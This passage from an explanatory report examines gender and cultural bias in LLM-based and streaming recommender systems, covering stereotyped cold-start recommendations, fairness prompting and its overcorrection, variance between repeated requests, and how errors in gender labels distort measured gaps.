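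*Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (Andre, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) tested the harder case, in which the model is given only a trait of the user, such as age, sex or language. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, two families of open models, produced gendered and cultural stereotypes when recommending music, films and colleges. Larger models were not consistently fairer. Both families are old by late-2026 standards, so newer models may behave differently.

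One defence of using sex is that a model that knows nothing else about a user has to guess from it, and a guess based on what most women like will often be right. This defence is weaker once the model has a listening history, because the user's own choices are better evidence than her sex. As with job recommendations, it is also weaker for colleges than for films. Ferraro and colleagues cite a study by Pierson in which women tended to oppose using gender in course recommendations because it made science courses less likely to appear for female students.

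*Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) warns that models trained on large collections of text may favour mainstream or culturally dominant items over local ones. Deleting the user's nationality from the request wouldn't fix this and might make it worse, because the model would lose the only information that could lead it to suggest local music.

Measuring the effect of a trait also requires measuring how much the recommendations vary when the same request is repeated. Suppose the list for "a woman" shares seven of its ten songs with the list for "a listener". If two identical requests share only eight songs, the trait accounts for much less than the full 30% difference. Recommendations also vary with the wording of a request, and *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems* (2026) notes that this sensitivity makes such systems less dependable.

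Users can ask the model to avoid bias without needing access to its internals. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) found that such instructions made recommendations up to 74% fairer, judged by how similar the lists were with and without the sensitive trait. In some cases the model overcorrected, even when it could infer the user's sex only from a pronoun. For example, a job recommender might create a new difference in the opposite direction by suggesting more engineering posts to "her" than to a user of unknown sex with the same experience.

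### How reliable are the labels?

Most of these results depend on knowing who belongs to which group. Last.fm users state their own sex, choosing one of two options or leaving it blank. For musicians, researchers usually rely on databases compiled by others. Ferraro and colleagues identified the sex of 64,745 solo artists in a dataset of about three million artists, so bands and obscure musicians are mostly missing.

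Spotify's gender labels covered about 86% of streams. If they covered the same proportion of the streams that users chose themselves, the true share for women and mixed groups could be anywhere from 19%, if all the unlabelled streams were by men, to 33%, if none were. That range is far wider than the 1.8-point difference between chosen and recommended streams. The large-scale data also couldn't distinguish non-binary artists from unknown ones. Even the team that labelled creators by hand couldn't find information on at least 300 others.

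Studies that guess sex from names, like the one on science videos, also mislabel some people. If 22 of 100 listeners are women and software mislabels 10% of each sex, it will label about 28 listeners as women, nearly eight of whom are men. If SLIM's true scores are 0.378 for men and 0.315 for women, the measured gap will be 0.043 instead of the true 0.063.

Random errors in inferring people's sex or race tend to hide gaps between groups, but errors that depend on behaviour can exaggerate them. If software guesses sex from musical taste, it will count women with typically male tastes as men, so the two groups will look more different than they are. Race inferred from surnames and postcodes, as in Meta's system for balancing adverts, has a similar weakness, because the guesses are probably worst for people who live outside their own group's usual neighbourhoods.

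Epps-Darling and colleagues suggest making comparisons and repeating samples rather than seeking exact numbers. An error that affects two measurements equally distorts the difference between them less than it distorts the measurements themselves. This would not help if playlists featured more little-known artists than users chose for themselves, because those artists' labels are most often missing.
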